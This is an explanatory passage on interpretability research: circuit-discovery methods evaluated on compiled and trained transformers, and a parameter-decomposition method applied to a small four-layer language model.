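Mondorf and colleagues first tested their masking method on four string operations compiled into networks with Tracr, and it recovered every unit of the known circuits. In the trained transformer, the method selected noticeably different units depending on whether removed units were set to their average value or to zero, even where both circuits reproduced the behaviour well. The tests on compiled networks had not revealed this dependence.

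Rankings of methods can change too. On the InterpBench networks, EAP with averaged gradients scored about as well as ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two on word copying in Pythia, using circuits of equal size. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 2 to 15 percent for EAP with averaged gradients and 88 to 96 percent for ACDC. EAP ranks each connection separately, so its top choices may not form a working circuit. This is only one task, but it shows that a method can rank the right connections highly and still fail to produce a working circuit.

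Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, carried a method from toy models to a real, if small, language model. It has four layers and 67 million parameters and learned from ordinary text. They build on stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts, and write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

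Each piece reads along one direction (v) and writes along another (u). A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can represent features in superposition. Training favours pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any input and the rest removable in any combination.

In toy models, earlier versions of the method had recovered known mechanisms that didn't line up with single units or attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar in the language model, where pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads but still have specific roles. For example, one pair of pieces together detects "it" with a linking verb such as "is". The pair is much like an AND gate, although its inputs are features the model learned rather than bits an experimenter chose.

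Success on toy models did not show that the pieces could be removed in any combination. The earlier method tested random combinations, and nobody had measured how well its pieces performed under the worst ones. With 20 unneeded pieces, there are about a million ways to choose which to remove, so random tests can easily miss a few harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore changed the training to search for the combinations that do the most damage.

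Bushnaq and colleagues had no known mechanisms to compare their decomposition with, so they judged it by other measures. Its pieces reproduced the model's output with fewer active parts than transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with a simpler function, and were about as easy to interpret. The researchers also used their account of the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they expected. A successful edit is better evidence than a plausible description, because a wrong account could have led them to expect the wrong change. But it supports only their account of the part they edited. They also note that calling any decomposition the true one assumes that a language model has true mechanisms to find.
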